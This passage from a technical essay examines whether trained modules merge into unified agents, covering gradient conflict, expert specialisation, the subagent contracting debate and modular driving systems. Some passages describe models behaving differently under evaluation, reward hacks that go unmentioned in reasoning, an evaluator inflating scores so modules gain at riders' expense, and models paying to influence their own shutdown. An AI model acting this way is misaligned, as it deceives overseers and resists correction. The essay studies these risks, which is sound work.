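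The weighted sum and the router are also less opposed than they appear in the essay. A model that is warm with riders and blunt with engineers has zero loss on both tasks, so it minimises any weighted sum of the two losses. A network can therefore minimise a weighted sum with either one mechanism or several, so merging the objectives doesn't necessarily merge the functions.

Routers are a safety concern because a model could behave well in situations that resemble its evaluation and differently elsewhere. The bus model might give accurate forecasts when an auditor asks for them and optimistic ones while it is planning. The essay suggests reducing the conflict between tasks so that the network is less likely to split. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, which conflicts with the helpful behaviour that the model learned in fine-tuning.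 In inoculation prompting, the prompt explicitly asks for such code, so writing it becomes a way of following instructions and the network can reuse what it already learned. The essay's explanation of this technique is plausible, but the essay contains no experiments.

### Memorising a moving target

An experiment raised in the essay's discussion tests part of the idea. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on sequences of pairs $(x_k,y_k)$. Each $x_k$ is a list of eight random numbers, and $y_k=t\cdot x_k$ plus some noise. The hidden vector $t$, called the "task", stays the same within a sequence. The network has to predict each $y_k$ from the pairs before it.

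During training, the tasks come from a list of $M$ vectors. One way to do well is to memorise the list and estimate $t$ as an average of its members, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs:

$$\hat t=\sum_{m=1}^M p_m t_m,\qquad p_m\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other way is ridge regression, which estimates $t$ from the earlier pairs without using the list:

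$$\hat t=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect those pairs. Memorising gives better predictions on the listed tasks, whereas ridge regression also works on new ones. Earlier research had found that transformers memorise short lists and learn something close to ridge regression from long ones.

Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues changed the list of training tasks during training, either by moving every task slightly at each step or by replacing tasks at random times. The faster the list changed, the fewer tasks the network needed to learn the general method. With 32 tasks, networks memorised a fixed or slowly drifting list, and updated their memory as it drifted. When the drift was ten times faster, they shifted towards ridge regression. Training became unstable when very short lists changed very fast.

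This is good evidence against the weighted-sum picture, at least when change is slow. Over a long enough run, the drifting tasks cover the full range of possible tasks, and ridge regression is the best method for that range. A network that minimised its average loss over the whole run should therefore have learned ridge regression. Some networks instead spent hundreds of thousands of steps memorising whichever tasks were on the list at the time.

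The cause is still unclear. It may be the number of different tasks the network has seen recently, or it may be that each update strengthens a general method that keeps working, while memorised tasks have to be relearned. Faster drift increases both the number of recent tasks and the amount of relearning needed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues suggest cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would make memories go out of date without adding new tasks.

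The experiment covers overwriting and general mechanisms, but not routers between different kinds of training. It changed the data while keeping the form of the loss the same, and it didn't vary how easily the network could detect a change. The essay's claims about routers remain conjecture, as does its use of two factors to predict which outcome occurs.

### Gradient conflict

Losses that share parameters can also interfere within a single step. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of two tasks' losses. A small step on task $i$ changes the loss of task $j$ by about

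$$\Delta L_j\approx-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j$$

If the dot product is negative, improving at task $i$ makes the network worse at task $j$. This is a gradient conflict.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, studied such conflicts in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning on chat and then on maths, or in the opposite order. Adding maths after chat lowered the chat score by 7.0 points. When maths came first, the model scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. They attribute this gap to the maths training, which they say made the model's answers less varied and so left it less able to explore during chat training.

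The order of training mattered even more for a Llama model. Its average chat score was 31.0 when chat came last and $-0.1$ when maths came last, so training on maths last almost completely overwrote the chat training. If training had minimised a weighted sum of the two losses, the score would not depend so heavily on which came last.

Mixing both tasks in every batch avoids long phases, but the gradients still often conflict. An existing remedy, gradient surgery, removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

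$$g_i'=g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j\qquad\text{if } g_i\cdot g_j<0$$

The corrected gradient has a dot product of zero with $g_j$, so a small enough step along it leaves task $j$'s loss almost unchanged. The program corrects $g_j$ in the same way and adds the corrected gradients.

Cai and colleagues apply this rule separately to each block of the network, such as an attention layer. They call these blocks modules, although the blocks have no assigned roles. Suppose a network has two blocks with one parameter each, and the gradients are $(1,2)$ for maths and $(3,-1)$ for chat. The dot product over the whole network is $3-2=1$, so ordinary surgery detects no conflict. But the two gradients for the second block have opposite signs, so surgery on each block cancels the second block's update and leaves the first block's unchanged.

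The scores below are averages across benchmarks.

| Model and training tasks | Simple mixing | Surgery on whole network | Surgery on each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, maths and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama, maths, chat and instructions | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

Working block by block added little with two tasks, where nearly all of the improvement came from gradient surgery itself, but it helped more with three.

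Two skills that use mostly different circuitry could still disrupt each other through the small parts they share. When Cai and colleagues left the normalisation layers out of the surgery, scores fell sharply on both maths and chat, even though these layers have the fewest parameters of any type of block they tested.

Training one part of a model's output can make that part less informative about the rest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that directly trained the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

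### Whether experts specialise

Developers can build the router into the network instead of hoping that training produces one. A mixture of experts contains several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that decides how much each contributes to the output:

$$\hat y=\sum_m p_m\hat y_m$$

Here $\hat y_m$ is the output of expert $m$, and $p_m$ is the weight that the router gives it. This design allows the experts to specialize, but training still has to produce that specialization.

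Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small models to find out how often that happens. They generated data using between 2 and 32 known rules and gave each mixture-of-experts model as many experts as rules. Ideally, each expert would learn one rule. In the simplest version, each rule combined two inputs with different weights, and the input included a label for the current rule.

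The researchers compared a single network with three mixtures. In the first mixture, the weights depended on the whole input, and in the second, they depended only on the rule label. In the third, the researchers assigned one expert to each rule. The third mixture usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. The first beat the single network, but often only slightly.

To measure specialisation, Mittal and colleagues calculated how much the choice of expert reveals about the rule:

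$$1-\frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

The mutual information $I(m;r)$ is zero if the choice of expert is unrelated to the rule, and $R$ is the number of rules. The score is 0 when each expert handles exactly one rule and 1 when the choice is unrelated to the rule. End-to-end training did better than random choices but fell well short of perfect specialisation. Some experts went largely unused while others handled several rules. Both problems got worse with more rules and persisted even when the router's only input was the rule label.

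So training on a shared loss can fail to produce specialists even when specialists would lower that loss. The experiments used small models and artificial data, though, and the researchers didn't tune the training settings for each model. They suggest adding a loss that balances the work among experts, which is common in larger mixtures of experts.

Experts that developers train separately and then combine have an advantage, since they are already specialised when joint training begins. But joint training can still change them. Mittal and colleagues use the example of a rule that tells the model either to add or to multiply 1 and 2. Suppose one expert has learned to add and answers 3, while another has learned to multiply and answers 2. On an addition question, a new router gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the combined answer is 2.9. With the loss $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$, the gradient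 for each expert's answer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat y_m}=p_m(\hat y-y)$$

This is $-0.09$ for the adding expert and $-0.01$ for the multiplying one, so training raises both answers. The adding expert was right, but it now overshoots to compensate for the other expert's contribution, and the multiplying expert moves slightly towards addition. The router also shifts more weight to the adding expert, so training changes both experts less. How well the experts keep their specialities depends partly on whether the router adjusts faster than they do.

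If the router uses only the expert with the highest weight, the answer is 3 and the loss is zero, so neither expert changes. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) use this kind of selection inside an ordinary image classifier. They divide a layer's neurons into groups and keep only the group that responds most strongly to each image, so the classification loss updates only that group within the layer.

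An extra loss encourages the groups to compete for images. Let $q(x)$ be the probabilities that the groups' responses give to each group for image $x$, and let $H$ be entropy, which is high when probabilities are spread evenly. The extra loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x[H(q(x))]-H(\mathbb{E}_x[q(x)])$$

The loss falls when each image clearly favours one group and when the groups get similar shares of the images overall. It doesn't use the images' labels.

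On a set of 100 image classes, a network with four groups in one layer reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and the selected group rose from 0.036 to 0.649, out of a possible 1.39. Related classes, such as dog breeds, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 groups, the method reached 56.8% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for a version with a separately learned router.

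Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same extra loss but with all groups active. These groups also developed recognisable specialities, but they relied on each other, and accuracy fell when only one group was active at test time. A network trained with one active group in each of two layers also lost accuracy when every group was active, falling from 59.4% to 36.2%. So a part of a network can have a clear speciality but be unable to do its job when the number of active groups changes.

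The groups' specialities may also be less distinct than the mutual information suggests. In one layer, switching off a group hurt its own classes more than others by 11.0 percentage points, only slightly more than the 10.6 points in the ordinary network. The gap between the two networks was larger in a later layer, where the figures were 18.2 and 6.8 points.

The main experiments used small image classifiers with one or two divided layers, and applied the extra loss throughout training. They are therefore stronger evidence that developers can create specialists than that the specialists would survive later training without the extra loss and with all the groups active together.

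## Whether modules with goals of their own would agree to act as one

In the mechanisms described so far, something outside the modules pushes them together, such as a gradient, a selection rule or a change in the data. Another argument is that subagents, which are parts of an agent with their own preferences, would join up voluntarily because each would get more of what it wants. If this argument applies to trained modules, blocking the gradients between them may not be enough to keep them separate.

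### A committee in which every member has a veto

A utility function gives each outcome a number. An agent maximises it by choosing whatever leads to the highest number, or to the highest average when results are uncertain. The rough conclusion of several theorems is that a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a system with incomplete preferences can do neither. A system has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it keeps whichever one it already has.

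Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give an example in which the two of them share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Lorell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

They sometimes get offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni. But Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The reverse swaps fail too, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

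This isn't the same as being indifferent. If the pair were indifferent, mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni would all have the same utility, but the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. So no utility function describes the pair's choices. Still, nobody can drain their money through a cycle of swaps, because every swap they accept makes both of them happier.

Wentworth argued that this example is typical. If a system chooses among finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, it behaves like a committee whose members each maximise their own utility function and can veto any change. Markets are the main example. Whether a market accepts a trade depends on which traders hold the wealth, and the traders never spontaneously redistribute it.

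The veto model was encouraging for anyone who hoped to build a capable system with no overall goal. Suppose one subagent in the bus agent aims to cut waiting times and another to cut costs. Under this model, the agent keeps its current timetable until it finds one that is at least as good on both. It never trades one aim against the other, and nobody can exploit it.

### The argument for a contract

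Wentworth later changed his mind. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) reconstructs the conversation that persuaded him. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would end up with one extra pepper. Soares expects capable traders to find some way to collect gains like this, because they value what they are trading.

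Wentworth and Lorell turned the idea into an argument about any committee with vetoes:

1. The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.
2. The vetoes therefore block the route from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both members would like the overall change.
3. Before any offers arrive, Wentworth can agree to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy if Lorell agrees to stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.
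4. By making each promise apply only with some probability, they can keep anchovy as common as before, so the contract only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni.
5. Any committee with this sort of gap can therefore sign a contract that benefits every member. Only committees without such gaps are stable, and a utility function describes their choices.

The fourth step matters because a simple exchange of promises can hurt one side. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pair has mushroom and is offered anchovy, and a 50% chance that it has anchovy and is offered pepperoni. If both drop their vetoes completely, Wentworth gains 0.8 on average and Lorell loses 0.1. If Lorell's promise applies only 40% of the time, each kind of swap happens 20% of the time. Anchovy is then as common as before, and each gains 0.2.

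A stable committee can still have gaps in its preferences if they are harmless. When the random draw lets Lorell keep the veto, the pair still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. But it now prefers both to mushroom, so a utility function can assign the two toppings the same value.

Wentworth and Lorell concede that they assume the members agree about which offers are likely, though they suggest that members with different beliefs might use bets or insurance instead. They also concede that bargaining could break down.

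### Two offers at even odds

A smaller example makes it easier to see what the contract depends on. Two subagents will receive one of two offers, each with probability ½. Offer X changes their utilities by $(+3,-1)$ and offer Y by $(-1,+3)$. In Soares's more extreme version, one trader gains a million dollars and the other loses a dollar.

With vetoes, subagent 2 blocks X and subagent 1 blocks Y, so both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer arrives, each expects

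$$\tfrac12(3)+\tfrac12(-1)=1$$

A single agent that maximised the sum of the two utilities would do the same, since each offer raises the sum by 2. The table shows the four possible plans and which weighted sum of the utilities would make each best.

| Plan | Subagent 1 expects | Subagent 2 expects | Best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Accept only X | 1.5 | −0.5 | Subagent 1 counts over three times as much |
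| Accept only Y | −0.5 | 1.5 | Subagent 2 counts over three times as much |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 | Neither counts over three times as much |

Refusing both is the only plan that no positive weighting of the modules' goals can explain. This is a small example of the contracting argument, because the veto policy is the only one that is wasteful and also the only one that doesn't look like the behavior of a single agent.

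The plain sum is arbitrary, though. Multiplying all of subagent 2's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but X then lowers the sum by 7. The subagents need some other way to decide how much each of them counts. Soares accepts this and expects them to rely on a shared idea of what is fair.

The deal doesn't require even odds. If X arrives with probability $p$, subagent 1 expects $4p-1$ and subagent 2 expects $3-4p$, so both gain as long as $p$ is between ¼ and ¾. Outside that range, randomising can still help. At $p=0.9$, they could accept Y every time and X one time in nine, for an expected gain of 0.2 each.

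### When one side knows more

The deal fails if subagent 1 already knows which offer is coming. If it is Y, subagent 1 would lose a point by signing, so it refuses. If it is X, subagent 1 would like to sign, but its willingness reveals that X is coming. Subagent 2 would then lose a point by signing, so it refuses. Both would have signed if neither had known which offer was coming.

Knowledge of the offer is less of an obstacle to agreement when it is less reliable. Suppose subagent 1 gets a hint that is right with probability $a$. After a hint of Y, it expects $3-4a$ from the contract, which is positive if $a$ is below ¾. It then signs whatever the hint, so signing doesn't reveal which hint it received. A longer contract also helps. If the known offer is followed by two unknown ones at even odds, a subagent that is certain to lose a point on the first offer still expects to gain one point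 overall.

Subagents may also hide how much an offer is worth to them, which can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. To get better terms, Subagent 2 might claim that it would lose four points from X, not one. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, where either might value it more. They proved that no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that the two trade whenever both would benefit. One critic of Wentworth and Lorell raised this theorem against their argument, along with the effort of writing contracts at all.

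The theorem limits the gains from bargaining but doesn't eliminate them. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible arrangement still captures about 84% of the potential gain. It misses the trades in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than ¼. A committee in this position would act partly like a single agent but would miss some worthwhile trades. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle for modules than for people, since the program that trains them can calculate every module's loss.

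The effort of reaching an agreement matters most when there is little to gain from it. If each subagent loses two points in reaching a deal, the deal is worth making when it covers a hundred pairs of offers but not when it covers only one.

### Avoiding waste without a contract

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose proposal for keeping AI systems easy to shut down relies on incomplete preferences, made a more basic objection. He said the argument covers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto" that compares the pizza on offer with the one in hand and ignores later offers.

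Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, excludes a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends at least as well for every member and better for at least one. Suppose the pair has mushroom pizza and knows that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni. The rule excludes keeping the mushroom, because the pair could end up with pepperoni, but it allows the pair to stop at anchovy. The pair therefore avoids the wasteful outcome and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

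Wentworth replied that agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, and that small examples hide this. Thornley answered that the rule also works with probabilities. If the chance of a later pepperoni offer is $r$ and the pair plans to accept it, taking anchovy is worth $1+2r$ to Wentworth and $3-r$ to Lorell. Keeping mushroom is worth 2 to Wentworth and 1 to Lorell. The rule, applied to these averages, excludes keeping mushroom whenever $r$ is at least ½.

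A separate dispute concerns how incomplete preferences should handle uncertainty. In one example, the contents of two closed boxes depend on a hidden coin flip. The first box contains a mushroom pizza if the coin landed heads and an anchovy pizza if it landed tails. The second contains the reverse, with slightly more cheese on each pizza, which everyone likes. Whichever way the coin landed, the pair has no preference between the contents of the boxes. But the second box gives the same chance of each topping, with more cheese. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it is irrational not to prefer the second box in cases like this.

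If they are right, a rational committee must ignore some of the objections its members would raise after seeing the result. This wouldn't settle the choice between X and Y, because the committee doesn't prefer either offer to getting nothing. To agree there, the members have to weigh possible gains against possible losses.

Thornley also argued that an agent with no foresight has no reason to complete its preferences, since it never finds out what it missed. Wentworth and Lorell mention another case, in which a far-sighted process such as evolution or gradient descent shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that such a process might complete the agent's preferences, but points out that this reduces waste only if some sequences of offers are more likely than others. The argument from a far-sighted process matters most for trained modules because it doesn't require them to negotiate.

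### Petersen's proof

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. The proof uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan. From the plans that remain, it discards any that it earlier judged worse than another of them. It may then pick any plan that is left, and never has to choose against its own preferences. With suitable planning, this works even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

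An agent might still complete its preferences gradually, as each choice rules out others. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows which choices it may face. It can happen when the agent meets options it had never considered, but Petersen proves that it is limited. Suppose the agent can compare two timetables only if they use the same number of buses. Each number of buses has a best timetable, and the agent's choice among these timetables always remains open.

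In the discussion of Petersen's essay, Wentworth objected that the rule moves all the trammelling to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen answered with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water, and might do so next time.

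Petersen and Wentworth are both right about the two offers. Petersen's rule excludes refusing both and allows any of the other three plans. Each of those plans maximises some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, so once the agent settles on one, it behaves like a single utility maximiser. The weights couldn't have been known beforehand, and the agent might settle on different ones on another occasion. Wentworth's point seems more important for judging whether decisions have merged, because an observer who knows the chosen plan can predict everything the agent does in that run. But Petersen's proof shows that avoiding waste doesn't force the subagents towards one particular goal.

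### What trained modules would need

This argument applies to trained modules only if they have preferences over outcomes, enough foresight to recognise a good bargain, a way to commit to it, and training that rewards it. Commitment is necessary because one subagent always regrets the deal once the offer arrives. When Y is offered, for example, subagent 1 would do better to take back its veto.

The bus predictor doesn't meet the first condition, because a disaster adds no more to its loss than a success does if both are equally easy to forecast. It predicts what will happen in the city, but its training doesn't reward it for anticipating its own later losses.

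The predictor also couldn't keep to an agreement with the planner. Suppose a bus is late half the time, and the predictor lowers its forecast of a delay to 40% to make the planner's timetable look better. Its average loss rises by about 0.02, and further training on that loss pushes the forecast back towards 50%. The planner can't do anything in return that would change those updates.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, get around the first condition by treating predictions as preferences. In their theory, a subagent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, and its utility from outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. Subagents combine by multiplying their probabilities, with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to one:

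$$P(o)\propto\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

A subagent benefits if its average utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. Two subagents with different distributions provably can't both benefit when there are only two possible outcomes, but they sometimes can when there are three or more.

For example, suppose one subagent assigns three outcomes probabilities of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95, and another assigns them 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. With equal weights, the combination is roughly 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. Each subagent's average utility rises from −0.224 to −0.207, because the combination puts more weight on the outcome they both favour. If they average their probabilities instead, average utility falls for both. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that simple averaging never benefits one subagent without hurting another.

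Their interpretation makes some sense for tendencies inside a language model, where the probabilities determine which word comes next. It fits the bus predictor poorly, because a forecast with a 90% chance of a traffic jam would count as a strong preference for the jam.

If its scores are equally accurate, the bus evaluator's loss is no lower when the planner chooses a timetable worth 9 than when it chooses one worth 2, even though the evaluator looks like a better candidate because it ranks outcomes.

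Ratings can be easier to predict for some timetables than for others, however, and this creates room for a bargain. Suppose timetable A has an average rating of 3.0 with a variance of 0.2, and B has an average of 3.3 with a variance of 0.8. With accurate scores, the planner chooses B, and the evaluator's average loss is 0.8. Now let the evaluator score A at 3.5. The planner switches to A, and its loss falls from −3.3 to −3.5. The evaluator's loss falls too, to

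$$0.2+(3.5-3.0)^2=0.45$$

Both modules do better on their own losses, and riders get the worse timetable.

Ordinary training on the evaluator's own loss wouldn't lead to this arrangement, because each update treats the rated outcomes as fixed. If people rate A, the gradient lowers A's score towards 3.0, and once the score drops below 3.3 the planner switches back to B. Training would reinforce inflating A's score only if it gave the evaluator credit for the effect of its scores on later data. A reward covering several updates could do that, as could selection by overall performance. The two modules could then reach this arrangement without either foreseeing or agreeing to it.

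Of the bus agent's three modules, only the planner has both foresight and something like preferences over outcomes, so it has no other module to bargain with. Modules built from capable language models could be different, because they might have goals from earlier training and can propose terms to each other in text. Freezing a module's parameters might even make its promises more reliable, since later training couldn't change its willingness to keep them. This is speculation, but the contracting argument is more worrying for such systems than for a predictor trained only on records.

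Training can also reward an agent for keeping its preferences incomplete. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent learns to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, which is meant to leave it with no preference about when it is shut down. The researchers then gave two language models new situations in which they could pay to influence the timing of shutdown. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

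The models also scored close to the maximum on the measure of usefulness. This is early evidence against the idea that training a capable agent must make its preferences complete. But the reward was designed to preserve this particular gap in the models' preferences, so the result is weak evidence about whether the gap would survive later training that rewards only task success.

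## Why developers train modules together

Modules may have little tendency to unite on their own, but developers often have a good reason to train them together, because a module trained alone can't learn which of its errors matter most to the rest of the system.

Suppose the bus predictor has four units of capacity to divide between a busy route and a quiet one, and its error on each route is one divided by that route's share. The predictor's own loss adds the two errors, so training settles on two units each. But an error on the busy route does nine times as much damage to the timetable. If the shares are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the total damage is

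$$\frac{9}{e_1}+\frac{1}{e_2},\qquad e_1+e_2=4$$

Equal shares give a damage of 5. Training on the timetable's results would move the shares to three units and one. This would lower the damage by a fifth, to 4, but make the predictor worse at its original job, raising its own loss from 1 to 1.33.

Joint training is most useful when developers don't know which errors matter. A developer who knew about the factor of nine could write it into the predictor's loss and get the same improvement without any gradient from the planner.

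### The dispute over AI services

Drexler pictures advanced AI as "Comprehensive AI Services", a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including the task of building new services. He accepts that end-to-end training is powerful but doubts that it suits very broad abilities. Witty conversation and skilful driving have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, so he finds it implausible that the best way to develop either is to train one undifferentiated system on both.

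He also expects focused components to generalise better. Children rarely chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds. A driving system that learned about people only from road data might therefore respond badly when a child runs after a ball. A system that used a separate, broader model of human behaviour would be more likely to respond well.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report, disagreed. He argued that, given enough computing power, data and model capacity, an opaque, integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services on any particular task. His main evidence was that end-to-end training had already beaten structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. He conceded that structured systems would cope better with situations unlike their training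 data, so he and Drexler were partly using different measures of success.

Drexler and Shah disagreed mainly about why people divide large tasks into parts. Drexler thought that organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning have few direct links with one another, whoever is doing them. Shah suspected that people divide up work because human brains are limited, and that a big enough network could do without the divisions. One commenter suggested testing this by connecting the inner layers of two networks trained on unrelated tasks and seeing how strong the connections became with further training.

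About two years later, Shah restated his view in terms of a threshold. Each task has some level of data, capacity and computing power above which an integrated system outperforms a structured one, and harder tasks have higher thresholds. At any given time, structured systems therefore handle the most complex tasks. As resources grow, integrated systems replace them, and developers build new structured systems for even harder tasks. Shah expected this to continue until AI was slightly beyond human level.

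The two positions are closer than they first appear. In correspondence with Shah, Drexler accepted that services could exchange opaque vectors and that developers could jointly fine-tune systems for common tasks. Shah replied that services will become more opaque as developers integrate them more, making it harder to work out what information a service lacks and to notice malicious behaviour. The French-to-English translator whose English deteriorated during joint fine-tuning is a small example of the problem Shah described.

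### Self-driving cars

Driving is a useful test because developers have tried both approaches. A conventional system has separate parts that detect objects, forecast their movements and plan a path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that this design simplifies debugging and lets engineers replace one part at a time.

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes two costs of training modules separately. Modules discard information when they filter their outputs before passing them on, and developers train the early modules without accounting for what the planner needs.

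*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a system built to address these problems. Its modules track other road users, map the road, forecast movements and predict which areas will be occupied, and a planner then chooses a path. The modules pass each other learned vectors instead of finished outputs such as boxes around cars, which should reduce the effect of earlier mistakes.

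UniAD's developers train it in two stages, according to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory talk on the project. They train perception first. They then freeze the encoder that turns camera images into an overhead view, and train perception, prediction and planning together. Starting with stable perception makes the joint stage converge faster.

Hu and colleagues also adjust the paths that the forecasting module learns to predict. If the tracker puts a car in slightly the wrong place, the car's recorded path may be impossible to follow from there without a violent swerve. They therefore change the path during training until it is physically plausible from the mistaken position. This makes the forecasting module's target depend on the tracker's error, which is a deliberate form of co-adaptation.

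*ProDrive* (2026) credits UniAD with establishing that joint training significantly reduces the errors that build up along a chain of separate modules. The size of the benefit is hard to judge, though. Weng and colleagues' system reduced the distance between planned and recorded paths by up to 28.8% and collisions by up to 43.3%, but compared with earlier systems that were also trained end to end. These figures measure the benefit of a better design, not of joint training over separate training.

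The tests themselves were also poor. In an open-loop test, researchers compare a planned path with what a human driver did in a recording, and the car never acts on the plan. Weng and colleagues found several flaws in how earlier papers had scored such tests:

- UniAD's average path error was reported as 1.03 metres, against 0.72 for a rival called VAD. Under one consistent method, the figures were 0.95 and 0.91, and UniAD had fewer collisions than VAD instead of more.
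- One scoring method gave a collision rate of 0.38% to the paths that human drivers had really taken, because it ignored which way the car was facing and used a coarse grid.
- A simple model with no perception at all had a lower path error than UniAD (0.56 metres against 0.83) and half its collision rate, largely because most of the recordings show a car going straight. In turns and lane changes, its collision rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.15% for UniAD.

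*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that UniAD had been shown to work only in open-loop tests. Some better evidence for going further than UniAD comes from *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), which describes a system that drops much of the modular structure. The system's collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. In a closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next, it beat VAD by 41 points on a driving score. This supports Shah's prediction that structure gives way, although VAD was also trained end to end.

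Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and found that many influential recent designs still keep maps, object representations or predictions of future states, but organise their training around the final plan. They also warn that path errors in open-loop tests provide only limited evidence of how safely a system drives. According to *AutoMoT* (2026), conventional end-to-end systems still struggle with rare scenes, the sort of weakness Drexler's playground example would lead us to expect.

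For safety, how a system keeps its structure matters as much as whether it does. In Weng and colleagues' design, the mapping and forecasting modules run alongside the planner. Training them improves the overhead view that all the modules share, but the planner doesn't use their outputs, and engineers can switch them off while the car is driving. If the forecast correctly shows a cyclist and the car still turns across the cyclist's path, the forecasting module has worked correctly, but its output won't explain the turn.

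### Tuning a planner to its partner

Language-model agents allow a cleaner comparison of separate and joint training. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a planning agent that divides a task into subgoals and a grounding agent that turns them into tool calls, such as a request to a calculator. The paper's method, MOAT, first trains each agent separately and then alternates between two stages.

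In the planning stage, the planner writes 15 lists of subgoals for a task. The program measures how well each list prepares the grounding agent to produce the correct tool calls, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a\mid x,s)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i\log P_g(a_i\mid a_{<i},x,s)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $s$ is the list of subgoals, $a$ is the correct sequence of tool calls and $P_g$ is the probability that the grounding agent assigns to each piece of $a$. Perplexity is low when the grounding agent assigns high probability to the correct calls. Training then makes the planner more likely to write the list with the lowest perplexity and less likely to write the one with the highest.

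In the grounding stage, the grounding agent generates tool calls from the planner's lists. A stronger language model corrects any wrong calls, and the grounding agent is trained on the corrected versions.

The table compares MOAT with Lumos, a method that trains the two agents separately. The scores are averages over three benchmarks used in training and three new ones.

| Base model | Familiar tasks, separate | Familiar tasks, MOAT | New tasks, separate | New tasks, MOAT |
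|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.1 | 44.1 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 60.4 |

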